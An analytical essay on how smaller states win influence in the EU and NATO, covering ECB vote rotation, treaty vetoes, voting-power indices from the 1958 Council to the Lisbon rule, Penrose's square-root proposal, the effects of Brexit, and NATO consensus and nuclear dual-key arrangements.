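The European Central Bank divides influence more evenly than the EU Council does. Its Governing Council, which sets interest rates for the euro area, consists of the six members of the bank's executive board and the governors of the national central banks. When the euro began in 1999, each governor had one vote, so Luxembourg's governor had as much voting power as Germany's. A simple majority decides interest rates, and nobody has a veto. Votes are weighted by each country's share of the bank's capital only on a few financial matters, such as the distribution of profits.

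Since 2015 the governors have taken turns to vote, because the euro area had grown and the council was becoming unwieldy. The governors from the five largest countries, ranked by the size of their economies and financial sectors, share four votes. The other 16 governors have shared 11 votes since Bulgaria adopted the euro in January 2026. The six board members always vote. Germany's governor can therefore vote in 80% of months, and a governor from a smaller country in about 69%. Every governor may attend and speak at every meeting.

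| Members of the Governing Council | Number | Votes at any one time | Share of the time each can vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive board | 6 | 6 | 100% |
| Governors from the five largest countries | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| Other governors | 16 | 11 | 69% |

The EU treaties forbid governors to take instructions from their governments, however, so French ministers did not gain control of monetary policy. Control passed from the Bundesbank, which was responsible for German conditions, to a common central bank that was responsible for the whole euro area and had a French governor on its council. That gave France a weaker right than a minister's vote, but more than it had before.

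It is difficult to show that the votes persuaded these countries to join the euro. Nobody offered them a single currency run by the Bundesbank, so they never had the chance to refuse one. Denmark, like Britain, secured the right to stay out of the euro, and its voters rejected the currency in 2000. The Danish central bank still keeps the krone tied to the euro, so it largely follows the European Central Bank's decisions without a vote on them. Danish voters apparently preferred keeping their own currency to having a small share in common decisions, even though the tie left Denmark little freedom to set its own monetary policy.

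### What vetoes achieve in treaty talks

Whatever their reasons for joining, smaller members have always had a veto over changes to the EU's treaties. Slapin tested whether it gives them real influence by comparing two theories about the conference that produced the Treaty of Amsterdam in 1997. In the first, formal rules matter most, so governments that want to keep things as they are should do well, whatever their size, because a new treaty needs everyone's consent; in the second, economic weight matters most, so the large states should do well.

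He divided the negotiations into 228 issues and, for each one, recorded the positions of the 15 member states and whether the final treaty included the proposed change. He then estimated how the chance of a change depended on the number of governments that preferred the status quo and on the balance of opinion among governments, weighted by the size of their economies.

The number of governments mattered in all six versions of his main analysis, but the weighted balance reached even weak statistical significance in only one. He also simulated votes on a proposal to make Council votes depend directly on population. The proposal's chance of success fell by 4.6 percentage points, from 28.8% to 24.2%, if Germany moved from supporting it to opposing it, and by 5.4 points if Denmark did the same.

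He also estimated each government's influence separately. Sweden had the most, and Denmark, Austria and Portugal also ranked high. France was the only large state among the most influential, while Germany's and Britain's positions barely predicted the outcome. Governments sceptical of further integration tended to win more often, as did those whose sceptical parliaments would have to approve the treaty.

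These results show that small states have more influence in treaty talks than their economies would suggest. They are less conclusive about the veto itself. Many governments had no recorded position on some issues, although Slapin's main result held under several assumptions about what those governments wanted. A single opponent also seldom blocked a change, and even when as many as four states preferred the status quo, the change was more likely than not to pass. A government can threaten to reject a whole treaty, but it can't credibly make that threat over each of 228 issues.

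Opposition was more effective on questions about the EU's own institutions. Once six of the 15 governments preferred the status quo, change became almost impossible. One would expect this if members protect the rules more carefully than everyday policy.

The power to veto treaties shaped the long dispute over the size of the European Commission, the EU's executive, through several rounds of negotiation. Large states wanted fewer commissioners than member states, while small states insisted on keeping one each. Germany and Britain backed a smaller Commission in 1993 but soon dropped the idea. The Amsterdam talks failed to settle the question. At Nice in 2000 the large states gave up their second commissioner, and the Lisbon Treaty then postponed a smaller Commission until 2014. Irish voters rejected that treaty in June 2008, partly because they feared losing their commissioner. They approved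 it in October 2009, after the other governments promised that every country would keep one.

### When a veto is available

Slapin then asks why some states can obtain a veto. In his model, an ambitious state wants far-reaching cooperation and a reluctant state wants only a little. Let 0 stand for existing policy and 1 for the ambitious state's goal, and suppose the reluctant state wants 0.2. If the reluctant state has a veto, it will accept anything up to 0.4, because 0.4 is as far from 0.2 as existing policy is. The ambitious state therefore proposes 0.4. If the reluctant state has no veto, the ambitious state proposes 1, which is 0.8 away from what the reluctant state wants.

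The reluctant state's bargaining power depends on what it would lose by leaving. If it would lose 0.5, it would rather leave than accept 1. The ambitious state can keep it by settling for 0.4, which means giving up 0.6, and will do so if it would lose more than 0.6 without its partner. But if the reluctant state would lose 0.9 by leaving, it will stay and accept 1, and the ambitious state has no reason to offer it a veto.

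A state therefore most needs a veto once leaving has become too damaging, but that is also when it is least able to obtain one. This supports the idea that weaker states should settle their rights before they join. It also suggests that very dependent states may have to join without those rights.

In the model, a stronger state has another reason to agree. The ambitious state might grant a veto for one occasion only, but it will offer a permanent one if it expects to be the reluctant state on some future question. The veto then insures both sides, so the agreement doesn't depend on either being generous.

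Slapin applies the model to Britain, which joined in 1973. In 1974 Harold Wilson's Labour government threatened to leave unless it got better terms. The threat was believable because in a survey that spring only 33% of British respondents thought membership was a good thing, compared with 67% in the six founding states. Margaret Thatcher later threatened to block Community business instead, and in 1984 she won a rebate of about two-thirds on Britain's budget contribution. Slapin argues that a threat to leave would have worked less well by then because Britain's economy was so closely connected with the continent's. The two episodes show a government changing from exit to veto as leaving became harder, but they cannot prove the model right, because they involve the same large country and exit costs are hard to measure.

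### Trade and national recovery

Many historians and political scientists don't treat reassurance as a central part of their explanation of European integration. Andrew Moravcsik argued in *The Choice for Europe* (1998) that governments integrated mainly in response to economic change, under pressure from producers who wanted profitable trade with neighbouring countries. On this view, the smaller countries joined because they needed the markets, and bargained over votes after deciding membership was worthwhile.

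The timing of Denmark's application fits the trade explanation well. Denmark did not join the Community in 1958, and in 1960 it joined the European Free Trade Association, a looser group led by Britain whose members set their own tariffs on imports from outside the group. Denmark applied to the Community when Britain did, in August 1961, stayed out after de Gaulle blocked Britain in 1963, and entered with Britain in 1973. The rights available to a small member had not changed much over that time, but Britain, a major buyer of Danish farm goods, was now joining. Britain's entry might also have reassured the Danes about France and Germany, as it would have reassured the Dutch, but trade is the simpler explanation.

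Eilstrup-Sangiovanni objects that trade can't explain why the six built common institutions. A free trade area covering most of Western Europe would probably have opened more markets to their exporters and limited their governments less. Many economists at the time expected only small gains from a customs union. Her objection is stronger for France and Germany than for the smaller states. Britain proposed a wide free trade area for industrial goods in 1956, and France rejected it. The Benelux countries could not have both the wider area and a common market with France, so the common market may still have been their best commercial choice.

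Moravcsik applied the same reasoning to de Gaulle, arguing that the French president's plans for political union were partly a diversion and that his main aim was a protected European market for French farm surpluses. Teasdale finds little support for this among other scholars. Robert Lieshout and two colleagues replied that, if commercial interests were enough, it would not have mattered whether the president was de Gaulle or Monnet. However, de Gaulle toughened the Fouchet Plan in January 1962, only after the Community had agreed on the basic regulations of its common farm policy, which fits Moravcsik's account.

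*Why the European Union Strengthens the State*, an earlier paper by Moravcsik (1994), argues that international cooperation strengthens governments against their own parliaments and interest groups, because ministers control the negotiations, know more about them than anyone at home, and can present the result as a package to accept or reject. A government might then want a Council of Ministers for a political reason, to keep decisions in ministers' hands, without any thought of restraining a stronger neighbour. This motive is plausible, but it doesn't fit the Dutch position of June 1950 very well, because a government that wanted to escape parliamentary control would have had little reason to ask for an international parliament to scrutinise the High Authority.

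According to the historian Alan Milward, depression, war and occupation had left most West European governments too weak to meet their citizens' demands for jobs and welfare. He argued that they integrated to rescue the nation-state, because they could carry out the necessary economic reforms only with their neighbours.

Belgium's position in 1950 supports him. At the Brussels meeting, a Belgian official put the price of coking coal at 640 francs a tonne in Belgium and 363 in Germany, and he thought Belgium would need a long time to reform its mines. Free competition with German coal could have ruined the Belgian mines. The delegations spent much of the meeting on a fund to help countries restructure and a scheme to even out prices. Belgium needed money and time as well as a say in the new Community, and the minutes don't show which it would have given up first.

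Milward's account and the reassurance account can both be right about Belgium. A government that joins to save its coal industry has good reason to worry about who will set the price of coal. It can therefore join for economic reasons and still care about the rules because it fears domination.

### A strong Commission instead of a veto

The idea that small states prefer strong common institutions challenges the emphasis on vetoes more directly. Bunse, Magnette and Nicolaïdis (2005) examined it in *Is the Commission the Small Member States' Best Friend?*, using more than 30 interviews, mostly with officials from Belgium, Greece, Finland, Hungary and the Commission. They found that small states at first feared that the executive would interfere too much in their economies and that France and Germany would dominate it, but over time came to see it as their strongest ally. A Finnish official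 told them that without a strong Commission "we are completely in the hands of France and Germany".

The Commission protects small states partly through its control over proposals. In most areas only the Commission can propose a law, so a group of large states cannot put its own text to a vote. Governments normally have to agree unanimously to change a proposal against the Commission's wishes, so one small state that likes the original can block the change, even on a subject where it has no veto over the law itself. The Commission can also withdraw a proposal if governments change it in a way that harms a minority.

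The Commission can also take large states to the EU's Court of Justice when they break the rules, whereas no veto could make a large neighbour obey an existing law. Bunse and colleagues counted nine pending cases from 2005 against large members and three against small ones. The figures suggest that large states are not immune from enforcement. They do not show that the Commission favours small states, since large ones may break the rules more often, as Bunse and colleagues point out.

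The alliance is limited, because small states agree with one another on little besides how the institutions should work, and the Commission does not take their side on ordinary legislation. The officials Bunse and colleagues interviewed thought the Commission was most likely to listen to a small state that approached it early, had the support of one or two large states, and had good contacts and technical knowledge. Governments also often change the Commission's proposals considerably before they become law. The officials' views in 2005 are only indirect evidence of what their predecessors wanted in the 1950s. The historian Morten Rasmussen argues that the founders designed the treaties around national governments and included supranational bodies mainly to make decision-making more efficient.

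Still, the preference for strong institutions explains some otherwise puzzling choices. The Benelux countries wanted an independent High Authority in 1950, Belgium and Luxembourg wanted an independent executive in 1961, and small states fought for 16 years to keep a commissioner who is not allowed to take instructions from them.

### Is "only when" too strong?

The claim that weaker states integrated only when they received binding rights contains three separate ideas: they asked for a say, they wanted a veto in particular, and they would have stayed out without these rights.

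Good evidence shows that weaker states asked for a say. The Benelux countries did so before the coal and steel talks opened, and again in the negotiations for the Treaty of Rome. They also received more influence than their size would suggest in the Council, the Commission and, later, the central bank.

The evidence about vetoes is mixed. Small states have valued a veto over treaty changes and used it to defend their other rights. For everyday decisions, however, the Benelux countries preferred majority voting under rules that gave them a fair share of the votes. This made sense because three countries that often agree can block many proposals together, while unanimity would also have let France or Germany block proposals the three wanted. Ireland's experience in 2008 suggests how a veto and a voice can work together, since its veto over the Lisbon Treaty preserved its seat on the European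 Commission, where no country has a veto.

The claim that weaker states would have stayed out without these rights is the least supported of the three. Showing that a right was necessary would require a case in which weaker states were denied it and refused to join. The Fouchet Plan comes closest, but it offered the Dutch and Belgians a veto, and they wanted other protections. In the other cases, the weaker states received some influence and joined. That fits equally well with the possibility that they joined for trade, recovery or security and took whatever rights they could get.

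Norway is a counterexample if integration includes more than full membership. In 1972 and again in 1994, its voters rejected membership, which would have given it votes in the Council. Since 1994 it has applied most of the EU's single-market law under an agreement that also covers Iceland and Liechtenstein. Its officials can comment on new laws while the Commission is drafting them, but Norway has no vote when the Council and the European Parliament adopt them. It can refuse to bring a new law into the agreement, though the EU may then suspend the related part of Norway's market access.

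## How much power does a weighted vote give a small state?

A state's vote in the EU Council may give it less power than its share of the votes suggests. Luxembourg held one of the 17 votes in the first Council of the European Economic Community. From 1958 to 1972, its vote could never change the result when ministers used weighted voting on a proposal from the Commission.

### Luxembourg's vote in 1958

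The Treaty of Rome gave France, West Germany and Italy four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A Commission proposal needed 12 votes to pass. Luxembourg had a quarter of West Germany's votes, though its population was about 200 times smaller.

The Banzhaf index measures how often a member's vote decides the outcome. Lionel Penrose, a British psychiatrist and mathematician, developed the idea in 1946, and the American lawyer John Banzhaf did so independently in 1965. To calculate it, we list every coalition, meaning every set of members that might vote yes, and pick out those with enough votes to win. A member has a "swing" in a winning coalition if the coalition would lose without that member. The member's index is its number of swings divided by the total for all members.

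Six states can form 64 coalitions, and *Voting in the European Union* (Życzkowski and Słomczyński, 2004) counts 14 that reach 12 votes. Eight contain all three large states, which together have 12 votes, with any or none of the other three. The remaining six contain two large states plus both Belgium and the Netherlands, with or without Luxembourg.

West Germany has ten swings. Four are in coalitions with Belgium, the Netherlands and one other large state. The other six are in coalitions with France and Italy that do not include both Belgium and the Netherlands, whose four combined votes could replace West Germany's. France and Italy also have ten swings each. Belgium and the Netherlands have six each, because both are needed whenever only two large states are in favour.

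Luxembourg's single vote gave it no power, because a proposal needed 12 votes to pass and every other state had an even number of votes. The other states' votes in favour therefore always added up to an even number. If they came to 12 or more, the proposal passed without Luxembourg. If they came to 10 or fewer, Luxembourg could raise the total only to 11.

For acts that the Commission had not proposed, the treaty also required the 12 votes to come from at least four states. The three large states therefore could not pass such an act by themselves, but they could with Luxembourg, which brought the total to 13 votes from four states. This was the only combination in which Luxembourg's vote changed the outcome.

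| Member | Votes | Share of votes | Swings on Commission proposals | Banzhaf index | Swings on other acts | Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, West Germany, Italy (each) | 4 | 23.5% | 10 | 23.8% | 9 | 21.4% |
| Belgium, Netherlands (each) | 2 | 11.8% | 6 | 14.3% | 7 | 16.7% |
| Luxembourg | 1 | 5.9% | 0 | 0% | 1 | 2.4% |
| All six | 17 | 100% | 42 | 100% | 42 | 100% |

Under the four-state condition, each large state had one fewer swing and each small state had one more. *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018) criticises the many textbooks that call Luxembourg powerless without mentioning this condition.

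A state that mainly wants protection may care more about its power to block proposals than its power to pass them. On Commission proposals, Belgium could defeat 6 of the 14 winning coalitions (43%) by leaving them, but could make only 6 of the 50 losing coalitions (12%) win by joining them. The high threshold made Belgium's vote much more useful for blocking proposals than for passing them, though it still fell well short of a veto, which would defeat every winning coalition.

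Luxembourg could also gain influence if the three Benelux countries settled their position by majority among themselves and then cast all five votes together. Luxembourg would decide that position whenever Belgium and the Netherlands disagreed, which happens half the time if each is equally likely to say yes or no. The bloc would decide the result whenever exactly two of the three large states were in favour, which happens three times in eight on the same assumption. Luxembourg's vote would therefore change the result 1/2 × 3/8 = 3/16 of the time.

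Belgium's vote would also matter 3/16 of the time, as often as it did without the bloc (6 of the 32 combinations of the others' votes). Belgium and the Netherlands would lose nothing by this measure, although each would sometimes have to vote for something it opposed. The three countries did cooperate closely and had their own economic union, but the calculation shows only what Luxembourg could have gained if they had always voted together.

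Luxembourg's inability to swing a vote mattered less in practice because the Luxembourg compromise of 1966 gave every member an effective veto until the mid-1980s, as Koenig and Braeuninger (1998) note. Luxembourg received a second vote in 1973, when Britain, Denmark and Ireland joined.

After Greece joined in 1981, Luxembourg had as much voting power as Denmark or Ireland, though it had two votes and they had three each. The other seven members each had five or ten votes, and the threshold was 45, so the three smallest could affect the result only when the others were exactly five votes short. Making up those five votes took two of the three, and any two would do, so the three were interchangeable.

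### From Nice to Lisbon

The Treaty of Nice, which governments negotiated in December 2000, gave Germany, France, Britain and Italy 29 votes each, although Germany had over 20 million more people than any of the others. Spain and Poland got 27 each, Luxembourg four and Malta three. In an EU of 25 members, a Commission proposal needed 232 of the 321 votes and a majority of the states. Any government could also ask for a check that the states in favour represented 62% of the population. According to Życzkowski and Słomczyński, a coalition that reached 232 votes was very unlikely to fail the other two tests, so the vote count nearly always decided whether a proposal passed.

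The draft EU constitution of 2003 dropped weighted votes. A proposal would need support from half of the states, representing 60% of the population. Governments raised the figures to 55% and 65% before agreeing on the constitution in 2004. French and Dutch voters rejected it in 2005, but the same voting rule went into the Lisbon Treaty.

Życzkowski and Słomczyński calculated the Banzhaf index under the Nice rule and the 2003 draft. The indices add up to 100%, so subtracting their separate figures for the larger members gives the combined figure for the ten smallest.

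| Member | Nice | 2003 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 8.6% | 13.4% |
| France | 8.6% | 9.5% |
| Poland | 8.1% | 6.7% |
| Hungary | 3.9% | 2.9% |
| Austria | 3.3% | 2.6% |
| Denmark | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Ten smallest members together | 16.9% | 19.0% |

The largest and smallest states gained, and those in between lost. Germany benefits from the population count, and Malta from the count of states, where it has the same weight as Germany. Poland and Hungary lost the advantage of the generous numbers of votes they had received at Nice. The Lisbon thresholds are higher than those in the draft, so the exact figures for Lisbon differ.

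Medium-sized states also lost some of their ability to block proposals as a group. Under the Nice treaty, Poland, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia together had almost two-thirds of the votes they needed to block a proposal, but under the Lisbon treaty they have little more than a third of the population they need, according to the campaign group Transport & Environment.

### Poland and the square root

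Poland's government accepted the new rule in 2004 "under considerable pressure", according to Gros, Kurpas and Widgren. Its successor reopened the question in 2007 and proposed instead a rule that Penrose had devised in 1946 for the United Nations. Prime Minister Jarosław Kaczyński said his government was "ready to die" for it (Taylor 2007).

Penrose wanted every citizen to have an equal chance of influencing the result, whichever country they lived in. If each country holds a referendum and its minister votes as the majority wished, a citizen's vote decides the referendum only when everyone else splits evenly. With three voters, the other two split evenly half the time. With five, the other four do so 3/8 of the time. For a large number of voters, n, the chance is about √(2/(πn)), so it halves when the population quadruples.

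Germany has 123 times as many people as Luxembourg, and the square root of 123 is about 11. A German is therefore about one-eleventh as likely as a Luxembourger to decide their own country's position. To make up for this, Germany should have 11 times Luxembourg's voting power in the Council, because giving it 123 times as much would favour Germans.

Giving states votes in proportion to the square root of their population does not guarantee them power in the same proportion, because power also depends on the threshold for passing a decision. Życzkowski and Słomczyński looked for a threshold at which each state's share of power would closely match its share of the votes. Their plan is known as the Jagiellonian compromise, after their university in Kraków. The best threshold is approximately ½(1 + √(Σw²)), where w is each state's share of the votes. Machover (2007), in *Penrose’s square-root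 rule and the EU Council of Ministers*, put it at 61.57% for the 27 members of the time. The 2026 populations give almost the same threshold, and Germany would have about 10% of the votes, Poland 6.7% and Luxembourg 0.9%.

Poland had its own interest in the plan. Its voting power was 95% of Germany's under Nice, and would have fallen to 50% under the 2003 draft but only to about 68% under the square-root rule. Machover reports, however, that countries of about 11 million people, such as Belgium, Greece and Portugal, would have gained most from replacing the Lisbon rule with the square-root rule.

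In *Invariably Suboptimal*, Kirsch and Langner (2008) tested different thresholds for the Nice and Lisbon rules. Neither rule came close to Penrose's standard, even with the best threshold they could find. Machover considers the Lisbon rule further from the standard than the Nice rule.

Whether this makes the Lisbon rule unfair depends on how people form their opinions. Penrose's calculation treats citizens' votes as independent coin tosses. But people in one country often share interests, such as a fishing industry or a border with Russia. If their views are correlated within countries but not between them, a calculation by Kurz and colleagues implies that a state's power should be proportional to its population. *Voting power in the Council of the European Union* (Petróczy and Csató, 2023) uses this standard. That standard is arguably more realistic for subjects that divide countries from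 one another, and it would leave small states with very little power.

Both standards are about equality between citizens. A government that worries about domination by its neighbours may want more power than either standard would give it. The EU's practice of counting states as well as people is easier to justify as protection against such domination than as a way of treating citizens equally.

Poland could have vetoed the new treaty, and in March 2007 it threatened to. The Czech Republic wanted some change to the voting system but did not endorse the square-root rule, and Machover describes Poland as "virtually isolated" at the June summit. Poland settled for a delay to the Lisbon rule, which did not take effect until 1 November 2014. For another 29 months, any government could ask for a vote under the old rule.

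Poland also secured a way to delay decisions. According to Transport & Environment, states with about 19% of the population, just over half the share needed to block a proposal, can hold up a decision while the Council looks for a compromise, though a simple majority can end the delay. Poland's veto over the treaty therefore gave it time and a right to further discussion, but not the voting rule it wanted.

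### Why three large states need a fourth

Under the Lisbon rule, states with more than 35% of the EU's population can block a proposal, but only if there are at least four of them. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427* (2025) sets the population figures for 2026. Germany has 18.47% of the EU's people, France 15.18% and Italy 13.19%, for a total of 46.84%. Because they are only three states, they can't block a proposal by themselves, even though the other 24 have only 53.16% of the population, less than the 65% normally needed to pass it.

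The three still need a fourth state, but it can be as small as Malta, which has 0.13% of the EU's population. Poptcheva and Devaney (2014), of the European Parliament's research service, explain that the four-state condition is meant to make it harder for large states to block proposals together.

The condition has almost no effect on the power indices. It rules out only 21 of the more than 67 million possible blocking coalitions, according to Petróczy and Csató. The indices may understate its importance, because they count an alliance of Germany, France and Italy as one coalition among millions, and governments are more likely to form that one than most of the others.

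Small states can also block a proposal if enough of them vote against it. A proposal needs the support of 55% of the 27 states, which means at least 15, so any 13 can block it. The 13 smallest have less than 10% of the EU's population. When the proposal comes from neither the Commission nor the EU's foreign policy chief, at least 20 states must support it, so the eight smallest could block it with about 3% of the population. As in 1958, small states get more protection when the Commission has not made the proposal. In practice, the smallest states do not vote as a bloc, and they seldom all share an interest in defeating the same proposal.

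Petróczy and Csató measure power under the present rule with another index, the Shapley–Shubik index. In this method, states join a coalition one at a time, and the state that turns it into a winning coalition is pivotal. A state's index is the share of all possible joining orders in which it is pivotal. Under the four-state condition of 1958, Luxembourg was pivotal only when it joined fourth, after the three large states. That happens in 12 of the 720 possible orders, so its Shapley–Shubik index is 1.7%, compared with 2.4% on the Banzhaf index.

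The Banzhaf index treats each state's vote as an independent coin toss, while the Shapley–Shubik index assumes that some proposals are more popular than others with every government. Petróczy and Csató think the second assumption is closer to how the Council works.

| Member | Share of population | Shapley–Shubik index |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 18.59% | 17.87% |
| Poland | 8.41% | 6.84% |
| Netherlands | 3.96% | 3.61% |
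| Belgium | 2.60% | 2.62% |
| Denmark | 1.31% | 1.70% |
| Luxembourg | 0.14% | 0.85% |
| Malta | 0.12% | 0.83% |

These figures use the official populations for 2023. Luxembourg's share of power is about six times its share of the population, but less than a quarter of the 3.7% that each state would have if all 27 had equal power. Twenty states have a larger share of power than of population, and together they have only a quarter of the EU's people.

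Giving small states more power can make it harder for the Council to pass proposals. About 13% of all possible coalitions can pass one today. In 2023 a Franco-German working group suggested extending majority voting and requiring the support of 60% of the states and 60% of the population. Petróczy and Csató calculate that these thresholds would shift power strongly towards small states, but that only 8.4% of coalitions could then pass a proposal.

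### After Brexit

Britain's departure in 2020 mainly increased the power of the remaining large states. Petróczy and Csató cite several studies that reached this result independently. *Brexit* (2018) reports an earlier calculation by Kóczy in which the smallest members' power indices fall.

One reason is the population test. *Double Majority and Generalized Brexit* (2018) gives Banzhaf indices for that test alone. Every remaining state in its figures gains because Britain no longer takes a share. But Poland's index rises by 31%, from 7.0% to 9.2%, while Denmark's rises by only 11%, from 1.1% to 1.2%.

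The other reason is rounding. With 28 members, 55% of the states came to 15.4, so a proposal needed 16 states, or 57% of the membership. With 27 members, it needs 15, which is just under 56%. This made the requirement for a minimum number of states slightly easier to meet, and small states get most of their power from that requirement.

If another country left the EU, a proposal would still need the support of 15 states, because 55% of 26 is 14.3. Petróczy and Csató note that a further exit would therefore help small states and harm large ones. A small state's voting power can rise or fall because of a decision by another country's voters, without any change to the treaty.

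### How often ministers vote, and who loses

Życzkowski and Słomczyński stress that the Banzhaf index measures potential power. It shows how much influence a state's votes would give it if every coalition were equally likely. In practice, some coalitions are more likely than others. Hungary and Portugal have almost the same population and almost the same index, but Hungary has been in the minority far more often because its government disagreed more with the others.

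The indices also don't account for who writes the proposal. The Commission will rarely propose anything that most governments are sure to reject, which means many of the coalitions the indices include never form. A model by Kleinowski, which Petróczy and Csató describe, leaves some of these out. In that model, the seven most populous states still became substantially better able to build a blocking coalition after Brexit, so this result does not depend on treating all coalitions alike.

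Some evidence suggests that voting power affects what states receive. Petróczy and Csató cite a study by Kauppi and Widgrén in which power politics explains up to 90% of how the EU budget is shared among member states. Later work found a smaller effect.

A bigger difficulty is that ministers often agree before they vote. *EU Council consensus now below pre-Brexit levels*, by the research firm EUmatrix, covers more than 1,700 Council decisions from July 2009 to March 2025. Ministers were unanimous in over 70% of decisions between 2020 and 2022, during the pandemic and the first year of the full-scale war in Ukraine. The share has since fallen below 60%, lower than before Britain left.

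The German research institute SWP found that governments generally look for consensus even when a majority could decide. SWP's *The State of Consensus in the EU* (2024), which covers public votes since 2010, shows that larger groups of states are almost never outvoted. This suggests that a small state can usually get the majority to keep negotiating if it has several allies, but has much less reason to expect this if it objects alone.

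Unanimous votes do not prove that small states got what they wanted. A minister who can see that a proposal will pass may support it in return for a small concession, or to avoid a public defeat. The voting rule has then affected the result, because every government knew who would have won a contested vote.

The records are also incomplete. According to Bochtler, Majewski and colleagues in *Documentation European Union Council Monitor*, the Council publishes its final votes on laws but not most of its other votes, including those on its negotiating positions. Their database of 1,635 votes therefore shows little about the earlier bargaining, or about proposals that governments dropped because they expected to lose.

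The states that lose most often are not the smallest. Before Brexit, Britain lost most often, though it was one of the three most populous members. SWP found that Hungary and Poland lost more often than most states, though slightly less often than Britain had. Poland has dissented somewhat less since Donald Tusk became prime minister in 2023. Sweden, the Netherlands and Austria most often resist the majority on the budget, while central European governments do so on migration, civil liberties and the environment.

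EUmatrix's *EU Council* (2026), published in March, identifies Hungary as the clearest outlier of the 2020s. That may change under Péter Magyar. In April 2026 Euronews reported that he supported Ukraine and further sanctions on Russia, but still opposed the EU's migration pact. Hungary has the same voting power under Magyar as under his predecessor, so if it starts losing fewer votes, the most likely reason will be that its government agrees with the others more often.

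## What can an ally block in NATO, and what can it not?

Any single NATO ally can block a joint decision, whereas a small state in the EU Council usually needs partners to block a proposal. The NATO veto matters most when a stronger ally needs something that only the alliance or the objecting ally can provide.

### How the allies decide

Every ally has an ambassador on the North Atlantic Council, NATO's main political body. The ambassadors keep talking until they reach a decision they can all accept, although NATO acknowledges that they sometimes "agree to disagree". The secretary general looks for acceptable wording, often in private talks with one or a few ambassadors, but can't overrule anyone.

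When a text seems close to agreement, the secretary general can circulate it under the silence procedure. A government that objects before the deadline "breaks silence", and the negotiations resume. NATO does not normally reveal who objected, but the name may leak if the subject is controversial, sometimes from the objecting government itself. NATO has no formal abstention, so a government unwilling to stay silent has to block the decision for everyone.

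NATO's committees also decide by consensus, as Traugutt notes in *Is Consensus Still Necessary Within NATO?* (2016), so an ally can stop a proposal long before ministers see it. After the dispute over the Iraq war in 2003, some US senators proposed abolishing the consensus rule, as FOI reports, but the allies kept it.

The consensus rule is only a custom, but under Article 10 of NATO's founding treaty of 1949, the allies can invite another European state to join only "by unanimous agreement".

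The treaty also leaves each ally largely free to decide how to respond to an attack on another. Under Article 5, an armed attack on one ally counts as an attack on all, and each must help by taking "such action as it deems necessary". CEPA, a US think tank, writes that the United States worded the article so that an aggressive European ally could not drag it into a war. Other allies therefore can't force the United States to send troops, even if all of them want it to. An ally also can't use its veto to stop another from helping an ally under attack.

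### Two keys for the Thor missiles

Nuclear weapons gave allies a strong reason to want a veto. A country with American missiles on its soil could become a target in a war it had tried to avoid.

Between 1959 and 1963, Britain's Royal Air Force operated 60 American Thor missiles from bases in England. The UK government's *Exchange of Notes* (1958) specified that Britain would own the missiles and provide the crews, the United States would keep custody of the nuclear warheads, and any launch would be "a matter for joint decision by the two Governments".

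When the defence minister, Duncan Sandys, presented the agreement to Parliament, an opposition MP asked what would ensure a joint decision. Sandys promised arrangements for rapid consultation but declined to describe them, according to Hansard (1958), the record of Parliament's debates. Another MP suggested that Britain was supplying money and labour for missiles that only the United States could decide to use.

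Under the system eventually adopted, a British officer's key started the missile and an American officer's key armed the warhead, so neither country could launch an armed missile alone. The system also allowed faster preparation. US law required American custody of the warheads, and if the Americans had stored them all at one base, preparing the missiles could have taken up to 57 hours. With the warheads and both officers at the launch sites, preparation took 15 minutes.

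Britain's veto was real, but it covered only those 60 missiles. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, crews brought 59 of them to readiness. Britain could have refused to launch them, but it had no veto over the bombers and missiles in the United States.

### The price of a key

In 1979 NATO decided to base American cruise missiles in Western Europe, and the first reached Britain in 1983. Britain had no key to them. Peter Blaker, a junior defence minister, explained: "That was our decision, taken in the interests of saving costs" (Hansard, 1981). In February 1983 he told MPs that under every earlier dual-key system the host country had owned and operated the weapon, apart from its warhead. He estimated that buying 160 missiles on that basis and running them for ten years would cost about £1 billion, not counting the crews' pay (Hansard, 1983).

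Britain relied instead on a promise of joint decision. Jones (2024), in *A matter of joint decision*, traces the procedures behind that promise to the Murphy–Dean agreement of June 1958. The agreement set out how the two governments would consult before using American nuclear forces based in Britain or British forces carrying American warheads. Later prime ministers and presidents reaffirmed it.

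British officials doubted that this would satisfy the public. According to a government record held by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, there was concern about control of the missiles among the government's supporters as well as the opposition, and only a dual key was likely to remove that concern fully. The government still chose not to buy one, which suggests that it trusted the American promise more than many voters did, or thought the extra reassurance wasn't worth £1 billion.

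### The Nuclear Planning Group

Joint control of particular missiles was never available to most allies. Instead they got the Nuclear Planning Group, a committee of defence ministers that the allies set up in 1966. According to NATO, only seven countries sat on it at a time in its early years. The United States, Britain, Italy and West Germany had permanent seats, and the other allies took turns. Every ally except France now belongs.

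The Nuclear Planning Group let allies discuss nuclear policy and plans, but the United States resisted giving them a veto over nuclear use. *A Nuclear Veto?* (Majnemer, 2025) reports that during the Cold War the United States promised only to consult allies if time and circumstances allowed. NATO's stated policy has since given allies much more say. In 2022 it said that a NATO nuclear mission needed the group's explicit approval as well as authorisation from the US president and the British prime minister. Because the group decides by consensus, every member has a veto on paper, even one as small as Luxembourg.

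Majnemer then asks what the allies could do if the United States went ahead without their approval. It keeps an estimated 100 nuclear bombs at bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey, with locks that prevent their use without American authorisation. Allies elsewhere could refuse to provide refuelling or reconnaissance aircraft, but the United States has its own.

A host country has more power if its own pilots are supposed to drop the bombs, because it can order them not to fly. This varies by base in Italy, where Italian aircraft would carry the 10 to 15 bombs at Ghedi but American aircraft would carry the 20 to 30 at Aviano. To stop the flights from Aviano, Italy would have to close its airspace or physically obstruct American forces.

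| Arrangement | Ally's right on paper | What the ally could do to stop use |
|---|---|---|
| Thor missiles in Britain, 1959–63 | Joint decision | Withhold its key and crews |
| Jupiter missiles in Italy, early 1960s | Joint decision | Withhold its key |
| Cruise missiles in Britain from 1983 | Joint decision | Object, or obstruct American forces |
| Bombs for a host's own aircraft today | Approval by the Nuclear Planning Group | Keep its aircraft on the ground |
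| Bombs for American aircraft today | Approval by the Nuclear Planning Group | Close its airspace or obstruct American forces |
| Bombs in another ally's country today | Approval by the Nuclear Planning Group | Refuse supporting aircraft |

A host that kept its aircraft on the ground might still be unable to block the use of the bombs it stores, because the United States could refuse to hand them over and send its own planes to collect them.

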